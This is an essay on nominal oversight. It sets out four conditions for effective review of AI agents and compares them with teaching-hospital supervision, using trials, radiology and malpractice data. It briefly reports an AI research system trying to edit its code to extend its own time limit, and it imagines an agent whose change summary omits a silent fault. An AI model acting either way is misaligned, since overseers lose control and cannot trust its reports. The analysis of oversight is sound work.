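# Nominal oversight when the supervised party is more competent than the supervisor

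## What is nominal oversight, and how do teaching hospitals supervise?

Much skilled work takes effect only after a second person approves it. In a teaching hospital, a resident (a qualified doctor training in a specialty) examines a patient with pneumonia, chooses an antibiotic and writes a plan for the next two days. The attending physician, who has finished that training and is ultimately responsible for the patient, reads the plan and signs it. Elsewhere, a payroll manager who has never learned to program asks an AI agent (a system that plans a task and carries it out with software tools) to rewrite the code that calculates overtime pay. The agent shows her a summary of its changes, and she clicks "approve".

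The attending and the manager are both supervisors, meaning they have the formal authority to approve, change or reject the work. Each has given a sign-off, or recorded approval. If the resident's antibiotic interacts badly with a heart drug the patient already takes, the attending has a fair chance of noticing, having prescribed for such patients for years. But if the agent's code skips every shift record that has an empty field, the manager cannot see that in the code and the summary does not mention it, so she approves the faulty code as she would have approved a correct version.

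Her oversight is nominal, which means that a supervisor formally approves work but lacks the knowledge, information, time or power to find and correct errors in it. The agent is the supervised party, the person or system whose work needs approval, and it is more competent than she is at this task.

Attendings sometimes sign plans unread, too, and this leaves the same record as a manager approving code she can't understand. But the attending would find the drug interaction if she had ten quiet minutes and a reason to care, while the manager would understand the code no better after a whole afternoon. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since the manager could learn to program in a year or two, so "cannot check" has to mean "cannot check with any effort the job would allow". Supervisors who could not check even if they tried are the harder problem, and more capable AI makes it common.

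Institutions have long dealt with supervisors who sign work they haven't read. According to CodingIntel's *CMS policy update*, Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, pays an attending physician for a visit conducted by a resident only if the records show that the attending was present for the key portions and took part in managing the patient, though notes by the resident or a nurse can prove the attending's presence. The medical-coding association AAPC reported that, under earlier guidance, a countersignature alone or a note such as "Agree with above" was not enough. Palmetto GBA's *Teaching Physicians*, a guide from a company that handles Medicare claims, allows the attending to insert pre-written text, but not if the resident's note also consists of pre-written text.

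All of these rules require evidence that the attending was present and engaged, on the assumption that such an attending can judge what she sees. The payroll manager could sit beside the screen for the full twenty minutes, write a note in her own words, satisfy every rule, and be no closer to finding the missing shifts.

### Four conditions behind a signature

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), from the research institute Data & Society, describes more exactly what her approval lacks. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well AI agents do ordinary lab tasks, and it names four components of effective oversight: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. A person can lose any one of these and still formally approve the work. Passi and Singh write that oversight "becomes nominal" when there is too little visibility or control.

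Knowledge means understanding what the system can do, where it tends to fail and what acceptable work looks like. One of the laboratory's tasks was to label when a walking fly's leg is on the ground and when it is in the air. Before trusting any labels, the lead researcher looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates these legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. Someone who doesn't know how flies walk can still approve the plot, but wouldn't recognize this error.

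Observation means being able to see and interpret what the system did to reach its answer. The same laboratory asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The correct procedure averages each fly's speed and then averages across flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance that fly's speed was close to the group mean, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and passed. The researchers knew how to do the analysis, but they found the fault only when they reviewed the agent's steps. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Such a review can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents produced a message log of 7,230 words to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents with the names of two cities.

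Control is the power to direct how the system works, for instance by limiting its tools or forbidding certain actions. Formal limits do not always give the supervisor control. In 2024, the company Sakana AI tested a system for automated research and set a time limit on each run. When some runs went over the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it.

Reviewers can also lack control when they are well qualified and have a readable record. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors knew the subject and could read the full conversations. But the lecturer wanted to judge the quality of their feedback before it affected students, so the team used it to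 update the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their corrections mattered. A study of eight tutors on one course cannot show how common this is.

Intervention is stepping in soon enough to pause, redirect or undo the work. An agent can make a wrong assumption in its first minute and build on it for the next nineteen, and some of its actions, such as deleting a file or making a payment, may be hard to reverse. Approval at the end comes too late to prevent any of this. Intervention also depends on the other three conditions, because a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. In the products Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly emphasised intervention, sometimes control, and gave less attention to knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh attribute this partly to a confirmation prompt being easier to build than a usable account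 of what an agent has done.

The four conditions are a framework, and this work did not measure how often each one fails. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They hold that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have the causal power to take it. They warn that responsibility without that power creates an illusion of human control, and that some oversight may not be humanly possible. The two groups cite much of the same earlier literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

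Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. Reliable systems probably make it worse; Passi and Singh note that an agent that is nearly always right encourages complacency. The term applies only to a person who has evidence against the output and could have used it. An attending who approves a computer's dosage despite an abnormal kidney test in front of her shows automation bias. The payroll manager has no such evidence that she can interpret, so training her to be more suspicious would make her reject more of the agent's work, both correct and faulty.

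### Being necessary and being useful

The manager is "in the loop", since nothing happens until she clicks, but Baum and Laux (2026) explain in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* why this is weaker than it sounds. They separate two causal positions. A human in the loop is a required step, without which the process yields no decision. A human on the loop stands outside a process that runs by itself, and can stop it or change what it would otherwise produce. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. A person is a gate if a computer acts only once she approves, and a switch if it acts unless she objects within, say, thirty seconds. Older scales of automation treat these as neighbouring degrees of machine authority, whereas Baum and Laux think they are different kinds of role.

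A compulsory sign-off is a gate, even when it becomes routine. Baum and Laux place oversight with the switch, because they take an overseer to be someone prepared and positioned to monitor the process and to intervene so as to reduce the risks substantially. A person who must click "approve" for every decision and does so without judgment is therefore not an overseer. One person can hold both roles, but Baum and Laux regard this as a design problem, because someone who has to act for the work to proceed may lose the distance needed to criticise it.

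Defining oversight as something outside the process is partly a choice of words. An attending who reads each plan before treatment and rejects the bad ones is surely overseeing something, and Baum and Laux would say that she holds both roles at once. Their most important point for nominal oversight is that a decision's needing someone's approval is not evidence that the approval improves it, and this holds however we define oversight.

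The approval record doesn't settle whether oversight is nominal either, because that depends on what the supervisor would do if the work contained an error. Baum and Laux point out that a watchful person who never intervenes still makes a difference, since they would have resisted a defective output. Two supervisors who each approved a hundred sound plans out of a hundred have identical records, even if only one of them would have stopped a dangerous plan.

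### More competent at what?

So far "more competent" has meant more skilled at the task, but a supervisor can bring more than skill. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits specialist training in the United States, lists six domains of physician competence in its *Glossary of Terms* (2026). They include medical knowledge, communication, professionalism and the ability to work within a system of care.

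Three dimensions of competence matter most for supervision: skill at the task, knowledge of the particular case, and knowledge of what the patient or organisation wants. A person can have one without the others. Baum and Laux give the example of a judge with a computer-generated score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The judge may know far less about statistics than the people who built the tool, but has seen this defendant, knows the details of the case and has to decide what the law and fairness require. The payroll manager cannot read code, but she knows that the warehouse staff have a separate agreement on Sunday pay and that the company would rather overpay by a little than end up in a dispute.

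A supervisor who has less skill than the system she supervises, but understands the case and the goal better, can catch mistakes about those two things. Her oversight of technique is only nominal. The manager will rightly object if the summary lists one Sunday rate for all staff, but she will miss the skipped shift records. So whether a person can oversee an AI system usually depends on the type of error.

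Her advantage must also come from outside the system. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care and whose sense of which patients are in danger has gradually taken on the system's own patterns. The clinician still forms judgments and can still override the system. But effective oversight requires an ability to assess the system that is at least partly independent of it, and this clinician has lost that independence. Something similar could happen to a manager who knows the pay agreements only from the agent's summaries.

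### How teaching hospitals arrange it

Hospitals rank their doctors by training. Doctors in their first year after medical school are first-year residents. They were traditionally called interns, but the ACGME had dropped that term by 2005 in favour of counting post-graduate years. After residency, a doctor can enter practice or train in a narrower field as a fellow. A paediatrician in the first year of a fellowship in children's hormone disorders, for example, is in post-graduate year four. The attending ranks highest and is the single identifiable physician ultimately responsible and accountable for a patient's care, though legal liability is a separate question. Senior residents and fellows also supervise junior residents.

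How closely anyone watches depends on the resident and the patient. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) distinguish three levels:

- Direct supervision: the supervising physician is in the room for the key portions of the encounter, or follows it live through a telecommunication link.
- Indirect supervision: the supervising physician is not watching or listening, but is immediately available to give guidance and to take up direct supervision.
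- Oversight: the supervising physician is available to review the care and give feedback after the resident has delivered it.

The last label is confusing because "oversight" ordinarily covers all three levels. ACGME posted a draft revision for comment in September 2026, with a proposed start in July 2028, that keeps the three levels and their names.

First-year residents must start under direct supervision. The programme then gives them more independence in steps, which is called graduated autonomy. The programme director evaluates each resident against specific criteria, and the faculty delegate parts of the care according to the patient's needs and the resident's skill. Faculty assignments must last long enough for the supervisor to assess what the resident knows. Residents must know the limits of their authority, and the programme must set out when they have to contact the attending.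 Some hospitals also let other staff see those limits. Oklahoma State University's *Supervision (S)* says that nurses there can check what each resident is cleared to do. Letting a resident do a defined task with less supervision is called entrustment, and each such decision relies on somebody who can tell good work from bad.

As a resident advances through the three levels of supervision, the hospital deliberately gives up two of the four conditions, observation and timely intervention. Under direct supervision, the attending observes the resident and can intervene in time. Under indirect supervision, she depends largely on the resident to recognise trouble and call. When she reviews a case afterwards, the patient has already had the treatment, and in Baum and Laux's terms she can correct only future decisions. The hospital can give up these conditions because the attending still has the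 knowledge to judge the resident's work. Residency prepares doctors for unsupervised practice in a specialty she already practises, and she has usually mastered what the resident is still learning. When she does look at a case, she can generally tell whether the plan is sound.

Medicine has exceptions, but its system of sign-off and stepwise independence developed around that assumption. With AI, the supervisor often lacks expertise rather than information or authority. The payroll manager can have a complete log of the agent's actions, a pause button and an undisputed right to reject the code, but she hasn't spent years doing the same work herself, as the attending has.

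## How much harm does supervision prevent when the supervisor knows more?

Attendings in teaching hospitals usually know more than the residents they supervise, so if approval prevents harm anywhere, it should do so there. The benefit in these hospitals is a rough upper limit on what a less knowledgeable supervisor could achieve. Measuring it directly would mean leaving some residents entirely unsupervised and counting the injuries, which no hospital would agree to. Researchers have instead compared closer supervision with ordinary supervision, counted how often attendings change a resident's answer, and studied the files of patients who sought compensation.

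### A trial of closer supervision

The most careful comparison is *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety* (Finn, Metlay and colleagues, 2018), a nine-month randomised trial on the general medical service of a large academic hospital. It compared two levels of supervision on work rounds, when the team reviews its patients each morning and decides what to do that day. Under closer supervision, the attending physician joined the rounds on patients already in the hospital. Under standard supervision, the residents did those rounds without her, though she was available if they needed her.

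Standard supervision was still fairly close. The attending met the residents later in the day to discuss the same patients, and attendings directly supervised new admissions in both arms, according to the summary of the trial (2019) on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site. According to Physician's Weekly, the attending also examined the established patients herself.

Twenty-two attendings took part, 15 of them with more than five years' experience. Each spent two weeks under one arrangement and two weeks under the other, in random order. This crossover design compares each attending with herself, so a few unusually strict or relaxed doctors can't skew the result. According to the trial's entry on MedPath, five research nurses looked for errors in medical records, incident reports and pharmacy logs, and asked the ward nurses for reports. Four physicians then classified each suspected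 incident without knowing who the attending was or which arrangement applied.

The trial covered 1,259 patients and 5,772 patient-days (one patient-day is one patient in the hospital for one day). The error rate was 107.6 per 1,000 patient-days under standard supervision (95% confidence interval 85.8 to 133.7) and 91.1 under closer supervision (76.9 to 104.0). The P value was .21, so if closer supervision made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

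The trial was too small to show whether closer supervision reduces errors. The observed error rate was 15% lower under closer supervision, which on a ward of 20 patients would mean about one fewer error every three days. A rough calculation from the two confidence intervals, treating the arms as independent, gives a range from about 35% fewer errors to about 11% more. The trial doesn't rule out a reduction of a third, which would matter to a hospital. MDedge, a medical news site, therefore went too far in concluding that an attending's presence on rounds "does not improve patient safety". Finn also reported no statistical difference in deaths, transfers to intensive care or length of stay, but a trial of this size could have detected only large differences in something as uncommon as death.

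The team also drew on pharmacy logs and nurses' reports, so the total may include errors that no attending on a morning round could have stopped, such as a dose given late in the evening. The more of these there are, the harder it is to see any effect of supervision on the other errors.

The trial also compared more supervision with somewhat less, in a programme that, according to MDedge, emphasised residents' autonomy. An attending had already supervised each patient's admission before the morning round, and would discuss the patient that day under either arrangement. If attendings catch most of what they will ever catch when they first review a case, an additional review will find little more. The trial can't confirm this explanation, and it doesn't show what would happen if nobody reviewed the residents' work at all.

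Closer supervision also had drawbacks. The team spent an average of 202 minutes discussing established patients with or without an attending present, but interns (first-year residents) spoke for 55 minutes with an attending and 64 without. With an attending present, 55% of interns felt efficient, compared with 73% without one. The share who felt autonomous was also lower with an attending, at 72% rather than 91% among interns and 58% rather than 97% among more senior residents. This may affect how well residents learn and also the supervision itself, since an attending has to hear an intern explain the plan to know whether the intern understands it.

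All 20 attendings who answered the survey rated the quality of care highly when they had taken part in rounds, compared with 16 of 20 when they had stayed away. Care may in fact have been better when they took part, since the error rate was lower in that arm. But physicians who didn't know which arm they were judging could not establish a difference, so a supervisor's impression that her presence improved the work is weak evidence that it did.

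Older studies point in the same direction as the trial's raw numbers. DARE's *A systematic review* (2013), a critical summary of an earlier review, reports that closer supervision of trainees was associated with better patient outcomes, but warns that the underlying studies were of limited quality. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* (van der Leeuw, Lombarts and colleagues, 2012) found 43 studies that compared residents' patients with those of fully trained doctors. Outcomes did not differ significantly in 31 of them, though residents took longer to operate in 12 of those 31. Similar outcomes under supervision could mean that attendings corrected the residents' errors, or that the residents made few errors. Worse outcomes without supervision would be stronger evidence that supervision prevents harm, but the review identifies only two studies that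 found them.

Supervision doesn't always bring a trainee's error rate down to the supervisor's. *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors* (2025) covers a single hospital, where drug errors occurred in about 0.1% of operations and caused no permanent harm. The risk was markedly higher when a resident or intern managed the anaesthetic under an attending's supervision than when an attending managed it. Even an attending who is beside the trainee and recognises the wrong drug immediately may be too late to stop the injection.

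### What attending radiologists change

Radiology allows a clearer count of how often supervisors change a resident's answer, because the resident records one before the supervisor does. At night, a radiology resident reads a patient's CT scan and writes a preliminary report, which the emergency doctors use to treat the patient. An attending radiologist re-reads the scan, often the next morning, and signs a final report. Both reports stay on file, so researchers can compare them.

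How often residents' readings are found to be discrepant depends heavily on what one counts. Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, counted every discrepancy that attendings noted over three weeks of night shifts in Nottingham, England, in 2022. Yang, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal imaging by on-call radiology residents*, compared residents' readings at a hospital in Incheon, South Korea, with a standard that combined the attending's report with findings from surgery, other treatment or the later course of the illness.

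The other two counts are narrower. *Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2022) covers only patients whom a hospital in Seoul contacted after they had gone home. *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees* (Friedman, Merman and Chopra, 2013) relies on emergency doctors in Toronto to log the changes they considered clinically significant.

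| Study | Preliminary readings | Changed | Consequences for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | 993 CT and MRI scans | 144 (14.5%) | 56 changes could have affected treatment; no documented harm after two years |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,132 patients with abdominal imaging | 64 (5.6%) | 33 patients had delayed surgery or another delayed procedure |
| Son and colleagues | 171,419 emergency patients | 759 (0.4%) | Of 686 with follow-up, 147 needed hospital admission and 41 had adverse outcomes |
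| Friedman and colleagues | 18,185 images | 28 (0.15%) | Doctors reported added illness in 3 cases, and no deaths or lasting effects |

The highest share is nearly a hundred times the lowest, and differences in counting rules probably explain most of the gap. The Toronto figure included only cases that busy doctors remembered to write down, and about two thirds of the images were plain X-rays, which residents rarely misread. The Nottingham figure includes minor changes, and 88 of its 144 would not have altered urgent care. Another 38 could have influenced urgent care but probably without lasting harm, and 18 concerned critical findings that would have changed treatment and might have affected the patient's long-term outcome. Attendings therefore changed about one report in seven, but only one in 18 in a way that could affect treatment, and one in 55 in a way that Dean and colleagues classed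 as major.

Residents made most of the important errors by failing to see something. Missed findings made up 45 of the 56 changes in Nottingham that could have affected treatment. Yang and colleagues classed 23 of their 30 most important discrepancies as errors of perception, and in 14 patients the resident had missed active bleeding. An attending may catch such a miss because she knows more or simply because she looks again. The second look may account for many of these catches, since the discrepancy rate in Nottingham was 12.7% for residents in their second year of specialty training and 14.4% for those in their fifth. But Dean and colleagues caution that the senior residents may have read harder scans, and Friedman and colleagues cite several studies in which errors became rarer with training.

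Radiologists disagree among themselves, so some of the changes attendings make to residents' reports are differences of opinion, and a few may make the report worse. Friedman and colleagues cite earlier work by Blane and colleagues, in which residents covering off-hours cases made errors less often than certified radiologists differed from one another. In Nottingham, the attending's version counted as right by definition, and a single resident graded how serious each change was. The Korean comparison is stronger on this point because surgeons often saw the bleeding or the blocked bowel directly.

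None of these figures is a detection rate, the share of errors in the work that the supervisor finds. If a resident and the attending both overlook a small bleed, their reports agree and the scan counts as a success. Dean and colleagues cite an estimated error rate of 3% to 5% in everyday radiology reporting, so this surely happens sometimes. A hospital's rate of changed reports could be low because its residents are excellent or because its attendings skim.

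A corrected reading helps the patient only once someone acts on it, so its benefit also depends on when it comes. In Toronto, the revised diagnosis arrived a median of 4.8 hours after the first one, and 19 of the 28 patients had left the emergency department by then. Friedman and colleagues describe how a patient with a headache might go home after a resident reads the scan as normal, and the attending might find bleeding inside the skull up to 36 hours later. In Seoul, recalled patients had higher odds of needing admission if the final report had taken more than nine hours, though the delay may not have caused this.

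Serious harm was rare even among patients with a changed report. Of the 41 adverse outcomes in Seoul, 40 were delayed operations and one was an admission to intensive care. No recalled patient died in hospital within 30 days. In Nottingham, a review of the records two years later found no documented harm in any of the discrepant cases. The attendings may well deserve credit for this, but Dean and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish the cause. Some patients would have come back anyway as their pain got worse, and another doctor would have found the problem.

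Other errors would have stayed hidden for longer. Tumours and other growths were the largest category in the Seoul study, with 180 of 686 cases. If nobody had re-read those scans, some patients might have waited months for a diagnosis, and any resulting deaths would have come well after a 30-day window. Counting the harm that occurred after a correction therefore understates how much harm the correction prevented, by an unknown amount.

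### What malpractice claims add

Scans are a narrow part of medicine, and errors in reading them are unusually easy to trace. Malpractice claims cover far more kinds of work. When a patient demands compensation for an injury, the insurer collects the medical records and other relevant material, and researchers can later read the whole file.

*Medical Errors Involving Trainees* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) used files from five US insurers on errors made between 1979 and 2001. Specialist reviewers found 889 cases in which a medical error had injured a patient, and in 240 of them a trainee had played an important part. A third of those 240 patients died. The reviewers judged that lack of supervision had contributed to 129 of the trainee cases (54%), compared with 46 of the other 649 cases (7%).

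The contrast is less dramatic than it looks. Most of the other cases probably involved fully trained doctors, who had no supervisor, and this partly explains why the 7% is so low. Poor supervision was also usually not the only cause, as trainee cases had nearly four contributing factors on average. Reviewers found errors of judgment in 72% of trainee cases and a lack of technical competence or knowledge in 58%, both weaknesses that supervision is meant to make up for.

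*An Examination of Medical Malpractice Claims Involving Physician Trainees* (Myers, Gartland and colleagues, 2019) covers more recent claims, closed between 2012 and 2016. It compares 581 claims in which trainees were directly involved in the harm with 2,610 from the same facilities in which they were not. Inadequate supervision contributed to 140 of the trainee claims, or 24%.

The two studies selected cases differently, so their results don't show that the problem halved after the earlier study. Singh and colleagues kept only cases in which a reviewer had found both an error and an important role for the trainee, whereas Myers and colleagues did not require a finding of error. The older data show some signs of improvement, with supervision problems appearing in 61% of trainee cases up to 1993 and 47% of later ones. Better supervision could explain that fall, but so could changes in who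 sued.

In 2026, CRICO, Harvard's malpractice insurer, reported on cases in Candello, its national database of claims. Of the cases alleging a failure to oversee residents and other trainees, 57% ended in severe injury or death, compared with 45% of all cases. Poor supervision may let errors grow until they do serious damage. The difference could also arise because teaching hospitals treat very sick patients, or because lawyers have more reason to look into the attending's supervision when a patient dies.

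None of these percentages gives the rate at which poor supervision injures patients, because the files cover only injured patients who made a claim. They omit everyone else whom residents treated under the same conditions. If attendings supervised poorly in 54% of all cases, including those that ended well, then poor supervision in 54% of claims is what we would expect if it made no difference. If they supervised poorly in only 5% of all cases, the same 54% would mean that poor supervision multiplied the risk about 22 times.

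The same gap makes it hard to judge how safe trainees are. Myers and colleagues found 581 trainee claims in a pool of 30,973, but that small share is reassuring only if trainees had treated many of the patients behind the full set of claims.

Hindsight is another problem, because the reviewers knew how each case had ended. A resident who looks after a feverish patient all night without phoning anyone seems sensibly independent if the patient recovers, but dangerously unsupervised if the patient dies. In the study by Singh and colleagues, one physician read each file, decided whether the patient had suffered an adverse outcome and how bad it was, and then judged what had contributed to it. A second physician re-read a tenth of the files. Their agreement on whether an error had occurred scored 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.74.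 Judging whether supervision was lacking seems at least as subjective as judging whether there was an error.

Claims also leave out the errors that supervision catches. If an attending notices a prescription for ten times the correct dose and cancels it, the patient isn't harmed and no claim is filed.

### How supervision fails, step by step

Claims are more useful for learning how supervision breaks down. An attending can prevent an injury only if she is present or the resident calls her. She then needs an accurate account of the problem and has to act in time.

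A supervisor's absence matters most when the work can't wait. Singh and colleagues examined 129 supervision failures, and in 106 of them the problem lay with the attending's supervision. In the study by Myers and colleagues, 104 of 140 supervision failures concerned procedures, and the most common final diagnosis in trainee claims overall was a puncture or laceration during surgery. A resident can phone about a puzzling blood test and wait ten minutes for an answer, but if the resident punctures the bowel during surgery, an attending elsewhere in the building can only help repair the injury.

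The best-known American case of poor supervision is that of Libby Zion, a young woman in generally good health who entered a New York hospital with an acute illness in 1984 and died within hours. According to LSU Law Center's *Supervising Medical Students and Residents*, her care was questionable and the residents treating her had been on duty for a long time. A grand jury found no criminal conduct but recommended shorter hours and more supervision for residents. Because the residents were both tired and largely on their own, we can't tell from her death whether shorter hours or more supervision would have saved her.

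When the attending is elsewhere, the resident has to decide whether to call. Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009), in *Preserving professional credibility*, studied that decision in three teaching hospitals in a Canadian city. They observed teams on general medical wards and in emergency departments for 216 hours, then held 36 longer interviews, using filmed scenes to bring out considerations that doctors might not mention unprompted. Trainees weighed how important the clinical question was and whether it fell within their role. They also considered how approachable the supervisor was, how much they wanted independence, and how asking for help would affect their evaluation.

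Trainees believed that asking too often, or about the wrong things, would damage their credibility. So they built a case for why the question mattered, worked out a plan before calling, chose whom to ask, or waited for a good moment. Planning first is good practice, and an attending may well prefer it, but waiting is riskier because it delays the patient's care. *'It's a Cultural Expectation...'* (2009), by the same researchers, describes trainees as reluctant to ask for help unless they believe they absolutely need it.

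A later review, *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training* (2018), describes similar worries about losing trust, autonomy and reputation, and a reluctance to contact senior doctors at night. Supervisors make this worse if they complain about earlier calls. The review adds that a supervisor's manner may matter only when the need to call isn't clear. If so, residents will still call about a patient whose heart has stopped, but some won't call about a patient who looks a little worse than yesterday, which may be when an attending's experience would help most.

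Some residents don't call their supervisor because they don't realise they are in trouble. CMPA, the Canadian association that provides doctors with legal protection, lists difficulty in judging one's own competence among the challenges for trainees. Someone has to examine these residents' patients, or at least read the charts, without waiting for a question, because residents who don't realise they need help won't ask even an approachable supervisor for it.

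A call can also fail because it conveys too little. Suppose a resident phones at two in the morning and reports that a patient has a mild fever but is otherwise stable, without mentioning that the patient's blood pressure has been falling since midnight. The attending recommends paracetamol and another check at six, which is good advice for the patient as described. In the claims that Singh and colleagues studied, about a third of the problems with handoffs (the passing of information and responsibility between staff) arose between a trainee and an attending, and four cases involved poor communication between them by telephone. In such cases the attending still has the relevant knowledge, but she applies it to the resident's summary and has no way of knowing what the summary omits.

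Finally, an attending may recognise the problem without anyone acting on it in time. The Toronto hospital required radiologists to alert the emergency doctor when they corrected a resident's report, by telephone if the matter was critical. In several of the logged cases, staff did not follow this protocol properly and the emergency doctor heard late. In other settings, people may be unsure whose job it is to act. For example, an attending who sees a dangerous potassium level on the chart may assume that the resident has already treated it, while the resident takes her silence to mean that it can wait. Singh and colleagues found unclear lines of responsibility in 14% of trainee cases and 8% of the others, and in 16 cases both a senior resident and an attending had failed to supervise. The claims reviewers did not separately count attendings who noticed a problem and let it pass, so it is unclear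 how common this is.

Hospitals have plausible remedies for most of these failures. CRICO advises teams to agree in advance on when a resident must call, and advises supervisors to make clear that asking for help is an expected part of safe practice. If the rule is, for example, that the resident always phones before moving a patient to intensive care, the resident doesn't have to decide whether calling will look weak. Attendings can watch risky procedures in person, and radiologists can issue final reports sooner. These remedies all work by bringing a capable supervisor to the case sooner or with better information.

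## What happens in medicine when the supervised clinician knows more?

Bringing a supervisor to the case sooner doesn't help if she can't judge the work. Some attendings, for example, are responsible for residents who use ultrasound machines that the attendings never learned to operate. Surgeons may formally supervise the nurses who give anaesthetics, and physicians sign agreements to oversee nurse practitioners whom they seldom see at work.

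### Bedside ultrasound

In bedside ultrasound, the clinician treating a patient does the scan herself to answer a narrow question, such as whether there is fluid around the heart. Emergency doctors adopted it early and hospital physicians more slowly, while medical schools began teaching it. As a result, many new residents arrive each year with a skill their teachers lack, according to *Teaching old dogs new tricks* (Restrepo, Heyne and colleagues, 2023). At Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, a group of 16 physicians does most of the residents' clinical teaching on the inpatient medical services. When the hospital began training these physicians in 2019, none had any formal education in diagnostic ultrasound, and many had practiced for more than 20 years without ever holding a probe.

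A resident who knows more than her attending may still not know much. Restrepo and colleagues cite a study that found considerable diagnostic inaccuracy among residents with only cursory training. Suppose such a resident scans a breathless man, reports that his heart is pumping normally and wants to stop his treatment for heart failure. An attending who can't read the scan may still object, because the man's neck veins are swollen and his legs have been filling with fluid all week. But if the resident overlooks a small collection of fluid around the heart that has caused no other signs yet, the attending has no evidence with which to question her reading.

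Schnure, Elfadil and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in Point of Care Ultrasound Familiarity Among Undergraduate Medical Clerkship Educators*, surveyed physicians who teach medical students at the University of Pennsylvania. In 2016, 34 of 45 were not comfortable interpreting bedside ultrasound scans, compared with 13 of 28 in 2022. Fewer than half of those invited answered each survey, and comfort is not the same as skill. Only seven people could be matched across both surveys, and their comfort had not changed. Schnure and colleagues suspect that the overall figure improved because the university hired and promoted younger teachers.

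They also point out that an attending who is uneasy with ultrasound can discourage trainees from using it or improving at it. A supervisor who can't check a method may approve it blindly or forbid it, and forbidding it deprives patients of whatever it would have found.

The largest survey of the problem comes from Japan and mostly covers experienced clinicians. In *Current Gaps in Point‐of‐Care Ultrasound Supervision in Generalist Practice in Japan*, Yamada, Kimura and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 835 physicians, who had graduated 24 years earlier on average, and 221 nurses and nurse practitioners. Of all respondents, 36.9% said they had no supervisor available for bedside ultrasound, inside or outside their workplace, as did 30.9% of the 735 who used it. Japanese doctors are allowed to scan any organ without specific training, and the country has fewer than 3,000 certified ultrasound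 specialists among nearly 350,000 doctors.

Nurses in Japan perform ultrasound scans under a physician's supervision, but no rule requires that physician to know ultrasound. Yamada and colleagues note that a supervising physician may therefore be formally present but unable to teach the skill. In their survey, 17.2% of the nurses and nurse practitioners reported having no supervisor available, and some of the others may have counted a physician who couldn't read their scans as a supervisor. Only about 5.6% of the addresses on the mailing lists produced a response, and the respondents were probably more interested in ultrasound than most. The survey also didn't measure whether patients were harmed.

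Massachusetts General dealt with the gap by training its supervisors. They began with a one-day course where they practised six kinds of scan on live volunteers. Three or four at a time then took longer training, which required 150 scans and a practical examination and usually lasted 12 to 18 months. By 2023, five had finished and four more were in training. The hospital offered the rest roughly monthly online sessions, and some of them learned to interpret images despite having forgotten how to obtain them. Interpretation may be the more useful skill for supervisors, since they mostly judge scans that someone else has made.

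Other departments can lend expertise in the meantime. Emergency physicians do most of the ultrasound teaching in American medical schools, according to Schnure and colleagues. Massachusetts General took its minimum standards from the emergency physicians' professional college and settled the details with its own radiology and emergency departments, so people who already had the skill decided when a supervisor was good enough.

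Stored images let an expert check an ultrasound scan without being at the bedside. In Boston, the trainer reviewed scans that the physicians had done alone, and kept reviewing their clinical scans after they qualified. As with re-read CT scans, a correction may come too late. A CT scanner records the whole abdomen, but an ultrasound clip shows only where the clinician pointed the probe, so the reviewer can't find fluid in an area the clinician didn't scan.

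This may be why clinicians want live help. When the Pennsylvania teachers rated how much different kinds of support would encourage them to scan, they gave real-time help from an expert 6.6 out of 10 and an image archive 5.0. In Japan, 56.3% of respondents wanted live online supervision, but only 2.1% said they had it. Restrepo and colleagues describe enthusiastic teachers and completed training, but they didn't measure whether patients benefited.

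### Surgeons and nurse anaesthetists

An attending can learn bedside ultrasound in about a year alongside her other work. But a surgeon who supervises an anaesthetic would need years of extra training to match an anaesthesia specialist, and is busy operating during the anaesthetic.

In the United States, both anaesthesiologists, who are physicians, and certified registered nurse anaesthetists (CRNAs) give anaesthetics. According to Dulisse and Cromwell's *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians* (2010), the nurses need at least a year of acute care experience and a two- or three-year master's programme in anaesthesia. Medicare requires a physician to supervise them, but that physician can be the operating surgeon.

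The surgeon knows the operation and can see how much the patient is bleeding, and the nurse anaesthetist needs that information. But the nurse chooses the drugs, adjusts the doses and manages the patient's breathing, and a surgeon with both hands in the abdomen can't easily take over. Dulisse and Cromwell report that surgeons now largely defer to anaesthetists at the operating table. The useful part of the surgeon's contribution is telling the nurse about the bleeding, which doesn't require authority over the anaesthetic.

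Since November 2001, a state's governor has been able to opt out by letter of the federal requirement that physicians supervise nurse anaesthetists. The governor must consult the state's boards of medicine and nursing, and must attest that opting out serves the state's citizens and is consistent with state law (*Assessing the impact of state “opt-out” policy on access to and costs*). Vermont became the 26th state to opt out in July 2026 (Vermont Business Magazine, *Vermont opts out of physician supervision of CRNAs*, 2026), and Ohio opted out the same month (AANA, *Ohio Opts Out of Physician Supervision for CRNAs*, 2026).

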